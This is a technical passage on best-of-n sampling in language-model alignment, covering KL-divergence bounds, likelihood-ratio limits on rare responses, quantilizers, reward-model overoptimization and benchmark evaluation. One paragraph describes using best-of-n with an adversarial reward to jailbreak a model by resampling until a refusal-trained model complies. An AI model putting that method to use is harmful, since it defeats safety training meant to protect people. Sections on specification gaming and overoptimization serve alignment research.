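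They also tested the estimator on the 9-billion-parameter instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2, a model from Google, at temperature 1. They chose four prompts from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions:

- "What is the capital of France?"
- a request to turn "It is going to rain tomorrow" into a yes/no question
- a request to describe the function of a computer motherboard
- a request for three tips for staying healthy

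One reward was the response's log-likelihood under the model itself, and another was the response's negative length, which favors short answers. For two of the four prompts, including the one about France, the formula was well above the estimator by n ≈ 20. The estimator was close to the bound based on ε∞, which the researchers approximated from 100 samples.

This is good evidence that the problem can arise with an ordinary model at an ordinary n, but weak evidence about how often it does. Beirami and colleagues describe the prompts as cherry-picked. The rewards also help to produce a gap. Log-likelihood gives the most probable response the highest reward, which makes ε∞ as large as possible, and short answers tend to be probable too. A reward that favored detailed answers would usually select less likely responses, and the formula would stay accurate up to a larger n.

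The estimator can also miss the effect of ties. If a passing solution to a mathematics problem has a tiny probability, d_n returns the formula's value even if half of all solutions pass. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) offers an alternative that uses scores instead of response probabilities. The paper studies soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n draws at random, with probability proportional to e^(βr), where r is the reward. As β grows, soft best-of-n approaches ordinary best-of-n, which picks the draw with the highest score.

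Their upper estimate is log n minus the entropy of those n selection probabilities, averaged over batches. For ordinary best-of-n, this is the average of log(n/k), where k is the number of draws that share the top score. With n = 16, the estimate is about 0.73 nats when half the responses pass and 0.40 when 1% pass, while the true values are 0.69 and 0.27. Without ties or repeats, k is always 1 and the estimate is log n, which is a looser bound than the formula. An experimenter can calculate both and use the lower one.

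Phan and colleagues also provide a lower estimate, which together with the formula brackets the true divergence. To compute it, one enters a winner into many fresh batches, each with n − 1 new draws, and records how often it wins. Multiplying this frequency by n estimates the winner's likelihood ratio. The average logarithm of these estimates across winners is, in expectation, no higher than the true divergence, and approaches it as the numbers of fresh batches and winners grow. The method requires a great deal of extra sampling.

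### The effect on published results

Where the formula is too high, published plots of reward or win rate against divergence place best-of-n too far to the right, because it actually reaches the same height at a lower divergence. Beirami and colleagues call the published curves conservative, meaning that best-of-n does at least as well for its divergence as they show. The error matters most when a plot also includes reinforcement learning, because researchers estimate that method's divergence directly from samples, so only the best-of-n value is inflated.

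For the coin, best-of-16 has a win rate of almost exactly 75% at a true divergence of 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats for best-of-16 and 5.91 for best-of-1,000, which has the same win rate. On the plot, the policy seems to keep moving away from the reference policy without improving its win rate, when in fact it has stopped moving.

A small share of simple prompts changes the average divergence only modestly. If a tenth of the prompts in an experiment behave like the coin and the formula is exact for the rest, the average divergence at n = 64 is 2.93 nats instead of 3.17. But if every prompt has a pass/fail grader, the divergence values along the whole axis can be wrong, and by different amounts for easy and hard prompts.

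Beirami and colleagues suggest that a company could use the upper bound to guarantee that a deployed policy stays close to a safe reference policy. An overestimate is harmless for that purpose, but an experimenter who wants to apply a known amount of optimization needs a more accurate figure, because best-of-n may apply much less than the formula indicates.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) lists the formula as an upper bound and credits it to Mroueh and to Beirami and colleagues. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* sets a divergence budget equal to the formula in one part of its analysis, but assumes there that independent samples almost surely have distinct rewards. This assumption is stronger than that of Beirami and colleagues because it rules out drawing the same response twice as well as ties between different responses. Under it, the formula is exact.

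*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) states the bound correctly but concludes that all reward models "face the same optimization pressure at a given n", which doesn't follow from an upper bound. In the earlier example with response probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%, best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.49 nats if the reward model ranks the 10% response highest, but 0.51 nats if it ranks the 60% response highest. Phan and colleagues found the same pattern for soft best-of-n in a model with eight outcomes, where moving the high rewards from likely outcomes to rare ones produced a much larger divergence. The conclusion may still be roughly right for that first paper's experiment, which sampled responses of up to 1,024 tokens at temperature 1. Repeated responses should be uncommon at that length, so the divergences would be nearly equal as long as the reward models rarely gave tied scores.

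## No response becomes more than n times as likely

Best-of-n can return only a response that appears among its n draws, so selection can't raise a response's probability above the chance of drawing it at least once, however highly a reward model scores it. The bound log n − (n−1)/n limits an average over responses, but this limit applies to each response separately, including those nobody has thought to check for.

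### Proving the limit

When all rewards differ, best-of-n returns a response y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, where F and F⁻ are the chances that a fresh draw scores no higher than y and strictly lower than y. Dividing by F(y) − F⁻(y), the probability of y under the reference policy, gives the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{\pi^{(n)}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = F^{\,n-1} + F^{\,n-2}F^{-} + \cdots + (F^{-})^{n-1}.$$

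The sum has n terms, and each is a product of probabilities, so none exceeds 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most n. For the 10% response in the earlier three-response example, the terms under best-of-4 are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, which add up to a likelihood ratio of 3.44.

In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) write the same ratio as a product of two factors. The first, Fⁿ⁻¹, shrinks quickly for low-ranked responses. The second lies between 1 and n, and is close to n for a good response that is unlikely to appear twice in a batch. So only rare responses near the top of the ranking become almost n times as likely.

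A second proof covers whole sets of responses and doesn't need distinct rewards. Let A be any set of responses with total probability p under the reference policy. The winner can belong to A only if at least one draw does, and all n draws miss A with probability (1−p)ⁿ. Therefore

$$P(\text{winner in } A) \;\le\; 1-(1-p)^n \;\le\; np.$$

The first inequality becomes an equality if the reward model scores everything in A above everything else. The proof doesn't depend on how the winner is chosen, so the bound also holds for tied scores, a human judge, or a reward model built to pick the worst response in the batch.

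Suppose one response in a million is harmful and the reward model scores harmful responses above all others. Best-of-64 returns a harmful response 0.0064% of the time, or about once in 15,600 answers. Best-of-60,000 does so 5.8% of the time, or about once in 17.

The limit applies equally to good responses. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, best-of-64 can't solve it more than 0.0064% of the time, even with a perfect reward model.

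### A small KL divergence gives no such limit

Consider a response with probability 10⁻¹² under the reference policy. A new policy gives it a probability of 0.1% and scales down everything else to make room. The divergence is

$$0.001\,\log\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}} + 0.999\,\log 0.999 \;\approx\; 0.02 \text{ nats}.$$

The response has become a billion times as likely, but the divergence is about a tenth of what the formula gives for best-of-2, which can at most double the response's probability. Best-of-n would need at least a billion draws to return this response 0.1% of the time, and the formula gives 19.7 nats for a billion draws.

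The KL divergence does limit rare events, but only loosely. If an event has probability p under the reference policy and P under the new one, the divergence must be at least

$$P\log\frac{P}{p} + (1-P)\log\frac{1-P}{1-p}.$$

Setting this equal to the formula's value for best-of-n gives the highest probability that any policy with that divergence could assign to the event. For the one-in-a-million harmful response, the results are:

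| n | Formula (nats) | Highest probability under best-of-n | Highest probability under any policy at that divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.0064% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.10% | 48% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 76% |

A policy that reinforcement learning has moved 3.17 nats from the reference policy might never produce the harmful response, but the divergence alone can't rule out a rate of 27%. This matters most when a reward model's errors have heavy tails, so that a few very rare responses get enormous scores.

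A limit on the likelihood ratio limits the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of that ratio. If no response becomes more than n times as likely, the KL divergence can't exceed log n.

### Other divergences

The data-processing argument that Mroueh used for the KL bound also works for other measures of how far best-of-n moves from the reference policy.

| Measure | Upper bound for best-of-n | n = 4 | n = 64 |
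|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | log n − (n−1)/n | 0.64 | 3.17 |
| Chi-squared | (n−1)²/(2n−1) | 1.29 | 31.3 |
| Total variation | n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)) | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Hellinger | 2(1−√n)²/(n+1) | 0.40 | 1.51 |
| Forward KL | n − 1 − log n | 1.61 | 58.8 |
| Rényi, order α | log(n^α/(α(n−1)+1)) / (α−1) | 0.83 (α = 2) | 3.47 (α = 2) |

As α grows, the Rényi divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio, and Mroueh's bound approaches log n, so the largest ratio is again at most n.

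Total variation is the largest change in the probability of any set of responses. For best-of-64, the set that changes most is the top 6.4% of responses, whose share of the output rises to 98.5%, a change of 0.92. Total variation is little use for bounding rare harm, because a change of that size would allow a one-in-a-million response to become 92% likely.

The forward KL divergence averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the winners. It is large because best-of-n can make a response almost arbitrarily *less* likely. Suppose half of a model's responses include a safety warning, and the reward model scores all of these below the rest. Best-of-16 would then include the warning only once in 65,536 answers. Responses without a warning start at 50%, so their rise to nearly 100% is within the event bound.

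The average likelihood ratio over the new policy's own responses equals the chi-squared divergence plus 1. For best-of-n, this average is at most n²/(2n−1), or about n/2. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) call the average ratio for a target policy its *coverage* by the reference policy. A low value means the reference policy already produces the target's responses reasonably often.

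Coverage limits how much larger a reward model's error can be on the winners than on samples from the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error on the winners is at most the root-mean-square error on reference samples times the square root of the coverage. That square root is 5.7 for best-of-64, so a reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.1 points on reference samples can be off by up to 0.57 points, on average, on the winners.

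Huang and colleagues prove that any method of sampling and scoring will, in some cases, fall short of a target policy by at least a quarter of √(C·ε²), where C bounds the target's coverage and ε² is the reward model's mean squared error. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n matches the best possible guarantee if the target policy's largest likelihood ratio is bounded, but it can do worse than other methods if only the average ratio is bounded.

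### Quantilizers

A q-quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, similarly makes no action more than 1/q times as likely. In the 2016 workshop paper *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers for AI agents, using a trusted base distribution such as the actions a human might take. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), an agent that samples from the top 10% of actions has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution, or 100 times if it samples from the top 1%.

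Best-of-n has the same guarantee as a quantilizer, with n in place of 1/q. If costs are never negative, the winner's cost can't exceed the total cost of all n draws, which averages n times the average cost of one draw. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states the quantilizer's guarantee in terms of reward. If the true reward is the proxy reward minus a hidden cost that averages k under the reference policy, a q-quantilizer's expected true reward is at least its expected proxy reward minus k/q. For best-of-64 and a hidden cost averaging 0.01 points under the reference policy, the expected true reward is at most 0.64 points below the expected proxy reward.

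If no response may become more than n times as likely, a 1/n-quantilizer gets the highest possible proxy reward, because it raises the highest-ranked responses to that limit before including any others. The average winner of best-of-64 is at the 98.5th percentile of the reference policy, compared with the 99.2nd for a 1/64-quantilizer. But best-of-n is somewhat safer in the worst case. If one response in 64 is harmful and the reward model ranks those responses highest, the quantilizer always returns a harmful response, while best-of-64 does so 63% of the time.

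Best-of-n is also easier to control, because a response can become at most n times as likely, whatever the prompt. One way to build a quantilizer is to draw responses until one reaches a chosen score, a method that Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. If the chosen score is the same for every prompt, the limit varies with the fraction of responses that reach it. On a prompt where one response in a million qualifies, that response becomes a million times as likely.

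Rewind-and-repeat does allow a simple estimate of the KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues prove that the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1), where M is the draw at which the method stops, equals the divergence on average. Stopping at the tenth draw gives an estimate of 2.8 nats.

The guarantee on expected harm holds only if hidden benefits don't offset hidden harms. Suppose 63 responses in 64 are one point better than their proxy reward indicates, and the remaining one is 63 points worse. The average error under the reference policy is zero. But if the reward model ranks the bad response highest, a 1/64-quantilizer loses 63 points every time, and best-of-64 loses about 40 on average. Carey proves that when hidden benefits have no upper limit, quantilizers have no performance guarantee.

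Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks: Mountain Car, Hopper and Video Pinball. In all three, a reinforcement learning agent earned a high proxy reward but performed badly on the true objective, and the quantilizers did better. But only the strictest quantilizer in Hopper did substantially better than an agent that imitated the human demonstrations. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, and Video Pinball was the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee. The trained networks only approximated a true quantilizer, so these results don't contradict the theorem, but they suggest that the guarantee may not hold for trained approximations.

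### When the reference policy is already bad

The limit is relative to the reference policy, so it offers little protection if that policy often produces harmful responses. If 10% of responses are harmful, the bound np for best-of-64 is 6.4, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. If the reward model scored harmful responses above all others, best-of-64 would return one 99.9% of the time.

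Beirami and colleagues note that an attacker can use best-of-n with an adversarial reward to jailbreak a model, meaning to get past its safety training. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time, an attacker who draws 300 responses has a 95% chance of getting at least one that complies.

The average rate of harm can also be low while the rate on particular prompts is high. Suppose harmful responses occur on only one prompt in 10,000, where they make up 1% of the output. The overall rate is one in a million, and best-of-64 can raise it to at most 64 in a million. On the affected prompts, though, the rate can rise from 1% to 47%.

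An experimenter needs to know p to use the bound, but harmful responses may be too rare to appear in a test. If N independent samples contain no harmful responses, the usual 95% upper limit on p is about 3/N. After 10,000 clean samples, the experimenter can say only that best-of-64 produces harmful responses at most 1.9% of the time. Lowering that figure to 0.0064% would take about 3 million clean samples.

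### Repeated rounds and repeated blocks

Generating n responses for every answer takes a lot of compute, so some developers train a model to imitate the best-of-n distribution directly, which is called distillation. If they then apply best-of-n to the distilled model, the limits multiply. Each draw in the second round is already the best of n, so the winner is the best of n² draws from the original model. After k exact rounds with the same reward model, the result is best-of-nᵏ. Sessa and colleagues use this in their training method, which can distill best-of-2 repeatedly while updating the model that supplies the draws.

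Three rounds of best-of-16 therefore amount to best-of-4,096. The one-in-a-million harmful response can appear in up to 0.41% of answers, compared with 0.0016% after one round. Ten rounds of best-of-2 amount to best-of-1,024. An experimenter who reports only the n used in the latest round may greatly understate the total optimization.

Adding up the divergences of the separate rounds also understates the total. The formula gives 1.84 nats for one round of best-of-16, so three rounds add up to 5.5 nats. But three rounds with the same reward model amount to best-of-4,096, for which the formula gives 7.3 nats. If the reward model changes between rounds, the final policy is no longer best-of-4,096, but it still can't make any response more than 4,096 times as likely.

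This limit applies only if each distillation is exact. Sessa and colleagues train their model to reduce its KL divergence from the best-of-n distribution in both directions, and they estimate each response's rank from a small number of samples. A low divergence would not rule out a violation of the limit, because a distilled model could be within 0.02 nats of best-of-16 and still return, once in 1,000 answers, a response that best-of-16 would return once in 10¹².

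In blockwise best-of-n, each choice can make a block up to n times as likely, and these factors multiply, so a response with b blocks can become up to nᵇ times as likely. For six blocks and n = 4, the limit is 4,096, although the KL bound that Beirami and colleagues prove is only 3.8 nats. Ordinary best-of-n with the same KL bound can make a response at most about 120 times as likely.

For example, suppose a harmful response consists of six blocks, each with a 10% chance of following the one before, so the full response has a probability of one in a million. If the reward model prefers the harmful version of every block, blockwise best-of-4 produces the full response 0.17% of the time. Choosing among four complete responses would require generating about the same amount of text, but would produce the harmful response only 0.0004% of the time. If one block instead had a one-in-a-million chance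 and the others were certain, blockwise selection would make the response only about four times as likely.

Smaller blocks weaken the limit further. Choosing between two candidates for every token of a 48-token summary could make a particular summary up to 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion, times as likely, while the KL bound is 9.3 nats. The KL bound grows with the average number of blocks in the selected responses, so a reward model that gives long answers higher scores raises it.

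## Why best-of-n serves as a yardstick, and how its curve is estimated

To find out how much optimization a reward model can withstand, an experimenter has to optimize against it and track the gold reward. Reinforcement learning can do this, but best-of-n is much easier to control. It has four advantages, each with a limitation: the experimenter chooses the strength in advance, the scale of the scores doesn't matter, there is nothing to train, and one pool of samples yields the results for every n.

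### Strength, scale and settings

The experimenter sets the strength of best-of-n by choosing n. With best-of-64, for example, the KL divergence from the original policy is at most 3.17 nats for any reward model. Someone who trains with PPO chooses a KL penalty and a number of steps, and learns only afterwards how far the policy has moved.

That figure is an upper bound, and tied scores can keep the true divergence well below it. If a reward model grades from 1 to 10 and most batches already contain several 10s, raising n changes little, so the gold reward levels off instead of falling. An experimenter could mistake this for robustness when the optimization has stopped.

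Because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, an experimenter can compare reward models with different scales without rescaling their scores. PPO depends on scale. Multiplying every score by 10 has the same effect on the penalized objective as dividing β by 10, so two reward models that rank all responses identically can produce very different policies at the same β.

Best-of-n can't reveal a problem with the size of the scores. A reward model that scores good responses only slightly above bad ones selects the same responses as one that separates them widely, but it may provide little signal for reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that both a reward model's accuracy and the variance of its scores on a policy's responses affect the outcome of reinforcement learning.

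Best-of-n also has no learning rate or training schedule to get wrong. *You Only Judge Once* (2026), a paper on reward models for images and video, shows how much such settings can matter. It reports four training runs with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. The runs combined two architectural choices with two settings of the learning rate and KL penalty. In one run, the policy ended up answering every input with repeated exclamation marks. In another, the hallucination rate rose from 39.6% to 52.1%. The other two runs showed no such failure. An experimenter who had only one of these runs couldn't tell how much of the result was due to the reward model and how much to the settings.

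But the reference policy has settings of its own, so a best-of-n result describes a reward model together with a particular reference policy. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which they had tuned with human evaluations. Malik and colleagues tried sampling from several well-trained models, but so many of the 16 responses to each prompt were correct that even a poor reward model would rarely select a wrong one. They used a weaker model instead, Tulu 3 8B SFT.

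### Estimating the whole curve from one pool

Running best-of-n many times and averaging the winners' gold scores is an obvious way to measure gold reward at a given n, but it is wasteful because each run uses n responses to produce one gold score. Running best-of-n 100 times at each of n = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 takes 12,700 responses per prompt.

In an appendix, Nakano and colleagues describe a better estimator. They sample one pool of N responses and average over every batch of n in it. A pool of 100 contains about 17 trillion batches of 10, but sorting the pool removes the need to go through them.

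Number the responses from 1 to N in order of increasing proxy reward, and let Gᵢ be the gold score of response i. Response i wins a batch if it is in the batch and the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses ranked below it. The number of such batches is C(i−1, n−1), the number of ways to choose n − 1 items from i − 1. The pool contains C(N, n) batches in all, so the average gold score of the winners is

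$$\hat{G}_n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, G_i.$$

The sum starts at i = n because a response with fewer than n − 1 others below it can't win. The weights add up to 1 because every batch has exactly one winner.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it gives the right answer on average over many pools. Any n responses from the pool are independent draws from the reference policy, so the expected gold score of their winner is the quantity we want to estimate. Since this expected value is the same for every batch, the average over batches has it too, even though the batches overlap and so aren't independent of one another.

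For example, a pool of four responses might have gold scores of 0, 1, 3 and 2, in order of increasing proxy reward. The proxy ranks them correctly except that it swaps the best two.

| Proxy rank | Gold score | Weight, n = 1 | Weight, n = 2 | Weight, n = 3 | Weight, n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
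| **Estimated gold reward** | | **1.5** | **2.17** | **2.25** | **2.0** |

At n = 2 there are six possible pairs. Response 4 is selected from three of them, response 3 from two and response 2 from one, so the estimate is (3×2 + 2×3 + 1×1)/6 = 2.17. Going from one draw to three mostly removes the two worst responses, and gold reward rises. At n = 4 the top-ranked response is always selected, so the proxy's one mistake takes full effect. Gold reward then falls while proxy reward continues to rise, which is a small example of overoptimization.

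The same weights work for anything an experimenter can measure on the samples, such as their length or how often they contain a refusal. Applying the weights to the proxy scores gives the proxy curve. The experimenter can also reuse the pool for many reward models, since each one only has to score and re-sort the same responses. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, on one set of samples with 16 responses to each prompt. Sharing the samples makes the comparison fairer, because no reward model is tested on a luckier batch than another.

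### Where the estimate becomes unreliable

The top-ranked response in a pool of N has weight n/N. In a pool of 1,000, that is 6.4% at n = 64, and the top 35 responses together carry about 90% of the weight. At n = 500, the top response carries half the weight and the top four together carry 94%. At n = 1,000, the estimate is the gold score of the top response alone.

For a large pool, the random error is about that of an average of 2N/n − 1 independent gold scores, if those scores scatter evenly around a smooth trend. With N = 1,000, that is about 30 scores at n = 64 but only 3 at n = 500. The estimator can't be used for n above N.

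Averaging over many prompts reduces the error. With 500 prompts, even the estimate at n = N averages 500 gold scores. On a single prompt, though, the right-hand end of the curve can be badly wrong. Estimates at neighboring values of n use nearly the same responses, so their errors are similar. If the response with the highest proxy score has a very low gold score, it pulls the curve down more and more as n grows, producing a smooth decline that looks like overoptimization. A second pool of responses would show whether the decline was real.

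The method also needs a gold score for every response in the pool, which is expensive if people have to supply them. Nakano and colleagues instead used a second reward model, the validation reward model, trained on a separate part of their comparison data. The original reward model can't provide these scores because best-of-n picks out the responses it overrates. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the validation model's scores would stay right on average at any n. But the models are likely to share some errors, because both learned from the same kind of comparisons. As n grows, best-of-n selects more strongly for the original model's errors, including the shared ones.

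Nakano and colleagues therefore expect the validation model to become overoptimized too, and to overestimate human preference at large n. They compared its predictions with human judgments for their 175-billion-parameter model and found that it predicted preferences well up to n = 64, where people preferred the best-of-n answer to an ordinary one 68% of the time. This is good evidence for the method up to about 3 nats, but the error could grow beyond that. They also endorse the method only for policies that haven't been through reinforcement learning against a reward model.

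### Testing ROUGE against learned reward models

Stiennon and colleagues had already used best-of-n to compare proxies in 2020. They compared ROUGE with three learned reward models at values of n up to 2,048, and people judged the selected summaries. Two of the reward models were the study's main ones, and the third was an earlier version of the smaller of those two, trained on about 75% as much data.

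The quality of summaries selected by ROUGE improved at first, but it peaked at a smaller n and a substantially lower level than with any of the reward models, and it appeared to fall much faster afterward. ROUGE did badly even though it is computed using a human-written summary of the same post, which gave it an advantage over the reward models.

An ordinary accuracy test also ranks ROUGE below the two main reward models, but it makes the gap look smaller. On pairs of summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, ROUGE agreed with human labelers 57.7% of the time, compared with 65.8% for the smaller main reward model and 70.8% for the larger one. Labelers agreed with one another 68.6% of the time. The best-of-n test shows that ROUGE is usable only for light selection, a limit that these accuracy figures don't reveal. ROUGE also did worse on better summaries. On pairs from models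 trained on human feedback, it agreed with labelers only about half the time, no better than chance.

The experiment covers only one task, and the published curves come without an estimate of how precisely they locate each peak. The difference between ROUGE and the reward models is large enough to hold despite these limitations, but finer comparisons among the three reward models are less certain.

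### Best-of-n in reward-model benchmarks

Most benchmarks for reward models involve no optimization. RewardBench, released in 2024 and the most widely used, pairs a good and a bad response to each prompt and measures how often the reward model scores the good one higher. This accuracy score takes little compute to obtain, but several studies found it a poor guide to a reward model's usefulness. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the performance of the policy optimized against the reward model, and concluded that accuracy alone may miss overoptimization. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results after training.

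One reason is that best-of-n depends on the reward model ranking the top responses correctly, while pairwise accuracy weights every pair equally. Sixteen responses form 120 pairs, and only 15 of these include the best response. A reward model could rank the best response last, get every other pair right, and still have a pairwise accuracy of 87.5%. The effect is milder in real reward models. In *You Only Judge Once*, two 7-billion-parameter reward models had similar pairwise accuracies on a video benchmark (68.4% and 67.0%), but one picked the best response 44.8% of the time and the other 36.6%.

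Newer benchmarks have moved closer to best-of-n. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. This differs from best-of-4 sampling because the benchmark's designers choose the responses, usually from several models, so that exactly one is right. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favor responses from the model they were built on, so mixing models also introduces a bias. Best-of-n avoids this bias because all the candidates come from a single policy.

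Researchers also use best-of-n to check reward-model benchmarks. Malik and colleagues had each of 113 reward models select from 16 responses on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The average score of the selected responses correlated with the RewardBench 2 score at 0.87, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) applied a similar check to 20 reward models, again with n = 16, and so did *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counseling dialogue.

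Such a check is only as reliable as its gold reward. *PRMB* measures the quality of the selected counseling responses with BERTScore, which compares a text with a reference text, and calls it "a surface-level metric". ROUGE, the measure that failed in the summarization experiment, also compares a text with a reference. A reward model could do well on this check by favoring responses that resemble the reference, whether or not they would help a client.

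*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) recommends that developers test how well a reward model picks the best of their own policy's samples. In the paper's image-captioning experiments, retraining a reward model on checked outputs from the policy improved its selections but lowered its benchmark accuracy.

### A score based on the whole curve

A test at n = 16 reaches only 1.84 nats, so it may miss errors that appear under stronger optimization. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) used the curve up to n = 1,024, or 5.93 nats. They tested 14 reward models on 500 mathematics problems, where the gold reward can be whether the answer is correct.

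They fitted a smooth curve g to the results when the reward model under test does the selecting, and another, f, for selection by the gold reward. Both are functions of x, the square root of the KL divergence. Their "degree of overoptimization" is the area between the curves as a share of the area under the gold curve:

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx},$$

where k is the end of the measured range. A reward model that selects as well as the gold reward has γ = 0. If its selections bring no improvement at all, γ is 1. With correctness as the gold reward and a math-trained version of Mistral 7B as the reference policy, γ ranged from 0.42 to 0.99.

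The name is somewhat misleading because γ combines overoptimization with a reward model's ordinary weakness at telling good answers from bad ones. A reward model that scored responses at random would have γ = 1, although its gold reward would stay flat instead of falling. A reward model whose gold curve rose slowly but never turned down would also have a high γ.

Scoring 1,024 solutions to each of 500 problems takes more than 500,000 evaluations per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a small benchmark that would predict γ. They tried 16 designs and reported r², the share of the variation in γ that each one accounts for. RewardBench's design for mathematics, which compares a human-written solution with an incorrect one from GPT-4, had an r² of 0.03 for the Mistral policy. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could do well by scoring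 short answers higher. The best design, with an r² of 0.94, used three correct and three incorrect solutions from a variety of models and counted a success only if every correct one scored higher than every incorrect one.

### Predicting the results of reinforcement learning

Developers often choose a reward model to train with, so a best-of-n test is most useful to them if it predicts the result of training. Kim et al. and Malik et al. each published both best-of-n and PPO scores for a set of reward models. These scores give the following correlations.

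| Experiment | Reward models | Range of best-of-n scores | Range of PPO scores | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Mistral policy, n = 64 | 10 | 26.2–56.2 | 26.0–30.2 | 0.85 |
| Kim and colleagues, Llama policy, n = 64 | 9 | 26.6–45.2 | 25.2–29.4 | 0.85 |
| Malik and colleagues, all reward models, n = 16 | 17 | 20.8–56.4 | 38.0–60.7 | 0.85 |
| The same, without three poor reward models | 14 | 48.0–56.4 | 54.5–60.7 | −0.54 |
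| The same, only good reward models matched to the policy | 9 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 | −0.11 |

(Malik and colleagues averaged over different sets of tasks for the two methods, so the levels in the last three rows aren't comparable between columns.)

In the mathematics experiments, reward models that work well for best-of-n also tend to work well for PPO training. Kim and colleagues report that γ predicts PPO results about as closely, with an r² above 0.7. But PPO accuracy varied by only about 4 percentage points in each experiment. On 500 problems, the standard error of a single accuracy near 28% is 2 points, so many of the differences between trained policies could be due to chance. For the Mistral policy, two reward models reached 56.2% and 46.0% with best-of-64, but both led to 29.4% after PPO.

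Kim and colleagues also advise against treating γ as the goal, because the benchmark designs most closely related to it weren't the best predictors of PPO results. One of these designs had an r² of 0.74 with PPO, compared with more than 0.83 for another design. They describe this as Goodhart's law applied to benchmark design. The advice is sensible, but the same uncertainty applies, since a difference of that size across about ten reward models is weak evidence for it.

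The high correlation between best-of-16 and PPO scores across Malik and colleagues' 17 reward models comes from three very poor models, including some they deliberately trained on reversed preferences. These are easy to identify from their best-of-16 scores. Among the nine good reward models that matched the policy and its training prompts, best-of-16 scores barely predict PPO scores. The model with the lowest best-of-16 score, 48.0, led to a PPO score of 60.2, while one with a much higher score, 53.6, led to 59.5.

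The negative correlation in the fourth row is mainly due to three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They had the three highest best-of-16 scores of the 17 reward models, but the policies trained against them with PPO scored only 54.5, 55.8 and 56.4, hardly better than the starting model's 54.1. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch of lineage between the reward models and the policy. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, which comes from the same base model as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct but went through different later training. Lowering the KL penalty didn't close the gap.

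They don't establish why lineage matters so much more for PPO. Both tests started from the same Tulu model, so these reward models could clearly rank its ordinary responses. Best-of-16 can't make any of those responses more than 16 times as likely, whereas PPO can move the policy toward responses the Tulu model would almost never write. The reward models may have been less reliable on those responses. If so, best-of-16 applied too little optimization to reveal the problem, and a larger n might have revealed some of it.

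Benchmark accuracy is no more reliable as a predictor. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found a negative correlation between RewardBench 2 accuracy and the improvement from policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO. Accuracy on prompts from the training set predicted the improvement substantially better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) checks its rankings against both best-of-n and PPO, and reports a closer match than other benchmarks. Malik and colleagues suggest that developers who plan to use PPO apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

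## How true reward rises and falls as n grows

When researchers use best-of-n to optimize against a learned reward model, the gold reward usually rises quickly over the first few draws, levels off, and then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues measured this curve in 2022 and found that a formula with two constants fits it well. Later papers report the same shape in other settings, including *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which shows it for several reward models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

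### The 2022 scaling law

The reference policy in the main experiments was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human-written answers to a wide range of instructions. Gao and colleagues used their 6-billion-parameter gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one with the higher gold score. They set aside a tenth of these comparisons and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the other 90,000. They then compared the gold reward of best-of-n with the divergence given by the usual formula. Writing d for the square root of that divergence, they found that

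$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

R is the gain in gold reward over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of the gold score. The constant α is the initial slope, and β determines how soon the gains shrink and turn into losses.

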